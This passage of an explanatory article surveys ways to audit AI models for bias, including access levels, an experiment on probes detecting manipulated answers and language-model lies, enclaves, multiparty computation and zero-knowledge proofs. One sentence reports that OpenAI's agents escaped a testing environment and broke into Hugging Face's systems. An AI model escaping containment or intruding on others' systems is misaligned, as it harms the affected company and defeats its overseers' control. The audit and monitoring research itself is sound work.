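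Companies can also disclose a system's design, which Cen and Alur call the model skeleton, without disclosing its weights. When the social network X published the design of its recommendation system, outsiders learned that it takes half of the posts for each user from accounts that user follows and half from other accounts. The screener's skeleton would reveal a separate filter on foreign phone numbers, but not how many points the screener deducts for a career break.

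Auditors can learn how a particular system behaves only from the trained model. Cen and Alur liken black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. Even with the weights, auditors need documents or interviews to learn why the developers made their choices, which matters because much of US law takes intent into account.

How much access an auditor needs also depends on who has to prove what. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. If the law presumes that the screener is fair, an outsider has to prove that it is unfair. If the law instead required the software company to prove that the screener's gap was below five points, the company could use its own weights and records, and the outsider would only need a way to check the proof.

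### An experiment on access, data and computing power

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much better an auditor does with more access, queries or computing power. Sarah Cen also wrote the earlier paper with Alur.

For the fairness test, the researchers trained 1,650 small neural networks on synthetic data. Each network took in five numbers, one of which recorded the person's group, and made a yes-or-no decision. To produce a wide range of gaps between groups, the researchers rewarded some networks during training for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it. The auditor was another neural network, called a probe. They trained it on 1,155 of the networks and their true gaps, then used it to estimate the gaps of 253 networks it had not seen.

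The probe received the answers to between four and 100 queries, split evenly between the two groups. At the lowest level of access, it received only decisions. Higher levels added the raw score and then the activations of the network's three internal layers. The researchers also varied the probe's size from about 500 to 200,000 weights, as a measure of computing power.

| What the auditor gets more of | Reduction in average error |
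|---|---|
| Access to internal activations | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Queries, for probes with at least 10,000 weights | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Computing power | 0.02 to 0.10 |

An error of 0.10 means the estimated gap is off by ten percentage points. Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the information the auditor needs. This supports O'Neil on the question her audits address, whether groups fare differently.

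The exact figures may not carry over to real audits. With 50 applicants per group, an auditor who counted the screener's decisions would typically be off by about eight points because of chance, so more queries unsurprisingly helped. The gain from internal access might differ in an audit with 770 queries. Real auditors also don't have 1,155 similar models with known gaps to learn from. The reductions come from the best of 64 runs in each setting, so an ordinary run might not match them.

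The probe had access to activations only for the applicants it queried, and it had no access to the weights. An auditor with the weights could run the model on as many applicants as they liked, so full white-box access would also solve a shortage of queries.

The results were very different when the auditor had to detect manipulation. The researchers trained 1,500 more networks and simulated a developer who sometimes replaced the network's response for one person with its response for another. The substitute was as similar as possible to the original person but had received the opposite decision with a similar level of confidence. With access only to decisions, the probe's AUC for telling manipulated answers from honest ones stayed at about 0.50, the level of guessing, regardless of the number of queries.

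The average AUC rose by 0.08 when the raw score was added, by 0.06 with the last internal layer and by 0.05 with the first. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and still contains some information about the person the network actually processed.

Those gains bring the average AUC to about 0.69, which is well short of reliable detection. If the software company changed ten of 400 answers, a detector of about that quality might flag four of the ten, along with about 60 honest answers. The simulated developer returned genuine activations from another person. A developer who could invent convincing activations would be harder to catch, though Goyal and colleagues expect inventing them to be more difficult than changing a decision.

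Auditors may still be able to detect manipulation from labels, despite the result for decisions alone. The probe had no independent information about the right answers, but an auditor can get it from verification queries.

A third test measured how well probes could detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Probes that used activations from one internal layer reached an AUC of 0.92 with 100 example conversations, while probes without activations reached only 0.90 with 3,000. But even probes with full access and the most data generalized poorly, averaging 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. An auditor should therefore be cautious about using such a probe to judge whether a hiring model gives false reasons for rejecting someone.

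Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor who cannot get internal access can sometimes ask for more queries instead. More queries would work well for measuring a gap but poorly for catching a dishonest provider.

### Running the auditor's analysis on the provider's server

A provider can let an auditor analyze a model's internals without giving away a copy of the model, an arrangement called de facto white-box access. One way to do this is through a research API. The auditor submits an analysis, and the provider's server runs it on the model and returns the results. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which the auditor first develops the analysis on a mock model and mock data, with full access to both, and then submits it to run on the real ones.

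The auditor cannot verify through the API alone what happened on the server, so they have to trust the provider to run the right analysis on the right model.

The results can also reveal the weights. An auditor might reasonably ask how many points each input contributed to an applicant's score. Dividing each contribution by the input's value gives that input's weight, so the breakdown of a single score can reveal all 20 weights. Subtracting the contributions from the score gives the constant. Casper and colleagues warn that someone could likewise reconstruct a larger network's weights if given the products of those weights and the network's activations. They suggest letting a provider object to particular requests and have someone adjudicate the dispute.

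This kind of access has no standard price or running time. Much of the cost comes from building an API that is both flexible and secure, which Casper and colleagues describe as an open research problem.

### Bringing the auditor to the model

Auditors can also work in a secure room at the provider's offices, where they have full access to the weights but may not take anything away. Inspectors in other fields already work on site. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. An auditor in the room can change the analysis as questions come up, which is harder through an API.

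The provider has to trust the auditor to keep its secrets, usually under a nondisclosure agreement. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly try to recruit researchers from their competitors. What an auditor could leak also depends on the model's size, because a visitor could memorise the screener's 21 numbers but would have to copy a file to take billions of weights. The auditor, in turn, has to trust that the model it inspects is the one customers use.

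The provider can still restrict what visitors examine. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. This took a modest amount of time, at most 18 person-days, but the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

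Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors report how much confidence their access allows, using four AI Assurance Levels. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company at the lower levels, but could rule out any significant deception by the company at the highest. The two highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The scheme covers safety and security at the leading AI companies, but a bias auditor could use similar labels to show whether a result depends on unverified claims from the provider.

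### Secure enclaves

An enclave is a protected area inside a processor where a program can run without the server's owner being able to read its data. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how someone at a distance can check what is running there:

1. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so the server's operating system cannot read it.
2. It calculates a digital fingerprint of the code and settings loaded into the enclave.
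3. The auditor sends a random number, and the processor returns a signed report that contains the number and the fingerprint.

The signature shows that the report came from a genuine processor, and the random number stops the provider from reusing an old report. Intel, AMD and Arm have versions of this technology.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) uses a secure enclave to test AI models. The provider loads the model and the auditor loads the test program and data, so neither side sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test, and the result goes into a public register with the processor's signature. Users can later check that the model they are using is the one that passed.

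The screener's fingerprint would have to cover both the program and the weights. If it covered only the program, the software company could pass the audit and then load different weights. With both covered, an employer could check that the audited version is screening its applicants, which an ordinary bias audit cannot show.

Both sides have to trust the processor's manufacturer. They also have to agree on the test program, because anything it outputs leaves the enclave, and a program that printed every score would expose the screener. The hardware can also fail, as it did in 2025, when researchers extracted secrets from Intel and AMD enclaves by attaching equipment to a server's memory. This attack requires physical access to the server, which the provider has if the enclave is in its own data centre.

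An enclave needs special hardware, but it runs the model's ordinary calculations, so it avoids the slowdown of computing every step on numbers that are encrypted or split into shares.

### Secure multiparty computation

Secure multiparty computation lets several computers calculate a result together without revealing the inputs to any of them. It splits each number into random pieces. For example, if only the last two digits of a sum count, 7 can be split into 35, 81 and 91, which add up to 207. Each of three servers receives two of the pieces. Those two could belong to any number from 0 to 99, so they reveal nothing about the 7.

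The servers can add hidden numbers by adding the pieces they hold. Multiplying hidden numbers is slower because the servers have to exchange messages. A model is mostly additions and multiplications, so the servers can run it without seeing the weights or the applicants' data.

*PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022) uses this to audit models for bias. The provider splits up its weights, and the auditor splits up the applicants' details and groups. The servers calculate each group's selection rate, and only the auditor can put the pieces of the result together. An auditor of the screener would learn the 50% and 40% selection rates without seeing any of the 770 individual answers, so it would have no answers to copy the formula from. The software company would not see the applicants' details, which solves the problem of sending it real people's records.

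The running time depends on how much the two sides trust the servers. In the table, a server that snoops follows the instructions but tries to learn secrets, while one that cheats may also break the instructions.

| Model and test data | Three servers, one may snoop | Three servers, one may cheat | Two servers, either may cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit model with 47 weights, 200 people | 1.4 seconds | 6.4 seconds | 4 minutes |
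| Image model with 1.48 million weights, 56 images | 30 seconds | 3.3 minutes | 12 hours |

With three servers, the provider and the auditor have to trust that no two of them will collude, but with two, each side can run its own server and trust nobody else. Pentyala and colleagues expect the time an audit takes to grow in proportion to the number of people and the number of weights. If so, a 770-person audit of the screener would take about a quarter of an hour at most, even with two servers, but auditing a model with billions of weights would take far too long.

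The method does not verify which model the provider submitted. The software company could submit the weights of a fairer screener, so the auditor would still need a way to confirm that employers use the audited model. Telling the provider the exact gap after repeated audits can also reveal people's groups, as in an ordinary audit.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights and a random number. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, and the provider cannot later claim to have committed to different weights. The provider then proves a statement such as "the model with this commitment has a selection-rate gap below five points on these applicants".

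Each later decision can come with a proof that the committed model produced it. A rejected applicant could then check that the company had used the audited screener, so this approach covers cases where the company is the only source of the model. Oblivious audits, which hide the auditor's choice of answers, cannot cover those cases.

The early systems handled only tiny models. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) showed that a company could prove the fairness of a small neural network while keeping the network confidential. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that this system could handle a network with 130 weights and took several minutes per proof. It estimates that a different method would need about four days (343,000 seconds) for a network with 62,000 weights.

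Most of that time goes on proving that the model gave a particular answer to each person. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by working from the weights and from statistics about the groups. For the screener, the calculation would be simple:

difference in average scores = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₂₀d₂₀

Each d is the difference between the two groups' averages for one input, such as three months for time since the last job. The software company could prove that the total is below a limit without revealing any of the w's. The relationship is more complicated in a neural network, so Zhang and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the gap based on how much each layer could enlarge a difference between the groups. Their system took 343 seconds to produce a proof for a network with 47 million weights.

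An upper limit can be much higher than the actual gap, so it may not show that a fair model is fair, although the limits tracked the measured gaps closely in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The statistics also have to describe applicants, the only people the screener judges. Zhang and colleagues suggest using census figures, but applicants may differ from the general population.

*ZK-SR117* (2026) instead proves the gap from individual records. It used 32,768 real mortgage applications from 2022, divided into 32 batches. Each batch took less than four seconds to prove, so the whole audit took about two minutes. The combined result was within 0.0029 of the true gap, which is more than precise enough for the screener's gap of 0.10. The design samples records at random to make it harder for a bank to pick favourable ones.

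With the proof, nobody has to trust the provider's arithmetic, but the auditor still has to choose suitable data. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that the data has to be independent of the model, because a provider that knows the test cases in advance can build a model that passes on them and behaves differently on new people. The provider should therefore commit to its weights before it sees the test cases. The proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond the statement it proves, though the published gap may reveal something about the people tested.

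Such proofs are much harder to produce for large language models. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that needed 15 minutes on graphics processors to prove that a single answer came from a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, a 770-query audit would take eight days.

### Releasing audit data privately

The provider can also run the model on its own records and give the auditor a disguised version of the results. *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) proposes this method for auditors who don't know what the provider's real users are like.

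An auditor who doesn't know which population a model was trained on may test it on the wrong one. Researchers trained a model on California census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Its gap between men and women in California was 0.01. When they measured the gap with people from other states, the result was off by about 0.13 on average. An auditor who used data from Utah or Wyoming would have reached the wrong conclusion about the model.

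In P2NIA, the auditor tells the provider how many records it needs and which groups it wants to compare. The provider adds the model's decision to each record. To protect the people in the records, it then either replaces some of the values at random or trains a program to generate artificial records with similar statistics. Both methods satisfy differential privacy.

When values are replaced at random, the chance of keeping the true one is

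p = e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

where k is the number of possible values. With an ε of 1, a yes-or-no entry stays true 73% of the time. If this happens to both the group and the decision, and the groups are of equal size, the screener's ten-point gap appears as about two points. The auditor knows p and can correct for this, but would need about 8,600 applicants per group instead of 385.

The artificial records worked better here than in the simulations by Zaccour and colleagues. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues attached the model's decisions first and set the generators to preserve the relationship between group and decision, which is what the auditor wants to measure.

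However, the privacy guarantee in their main comparisons was weak. They used an ε of 10, which in the worst case would let someone who was 50% sure of a fact about a person become more than 99.99% sure. Stricter settings made the estimates less accurate. They also compared the method with a simulated auditor who invented people by choosing each characteristic at random, and a real auditor could do better than that.

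The auditor has to trust the provider to label its records honestly and not leave out inconvenient ones. Differential privacy protects the people in the records but not the screener, because thousands of records with decisions attached would be good material for copying it, even with some noise.

### The least access that answers the question

An auditor can limit what the provider has to expose by first deciding what question to answer, then requesting only the access needed to answer it. The EU's AI Act similarly treats access to source code as a last resort.

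| Question | Least access that answers it | How to limit exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat two otherwise identical applicants differently? | Black-box access with labels, or with scores if the difference may be small | Use invented applicants |
| Does it select real groups at different rates? | Black-box access and a sample of real applicants, or records of past decisions | Use multiparty computation, or release only totals for each group |
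| Do the groups differ in who is finally hired? | The employer's records | Release only totals for each group |
| Do employers get the same model as the auditor? | An employer's account for spot checks; an enclave or zero-knowledge proof to cover every decision | Keep the weights inside the enclave or behind a commitment |
| Which inputs produce the gap? | Exact scores for a simple formula; internal analysis for a large network | Bind the auditor by contract, because the answer may reveal weights |
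| Does a language model use race itself, or something associated with it? | Activations and permission to alter them | Use a research API |
| Did a separate filter reject people? | The system's design and logs | Leave out the weights |
| Could a fairer model do the job as well? | Training data and the ability to train alternatives | Work in a secure room |
| Did the company know about the gap? | Internal test results, documents and interviews | Use a nondisclosure agreement and publish a summary |
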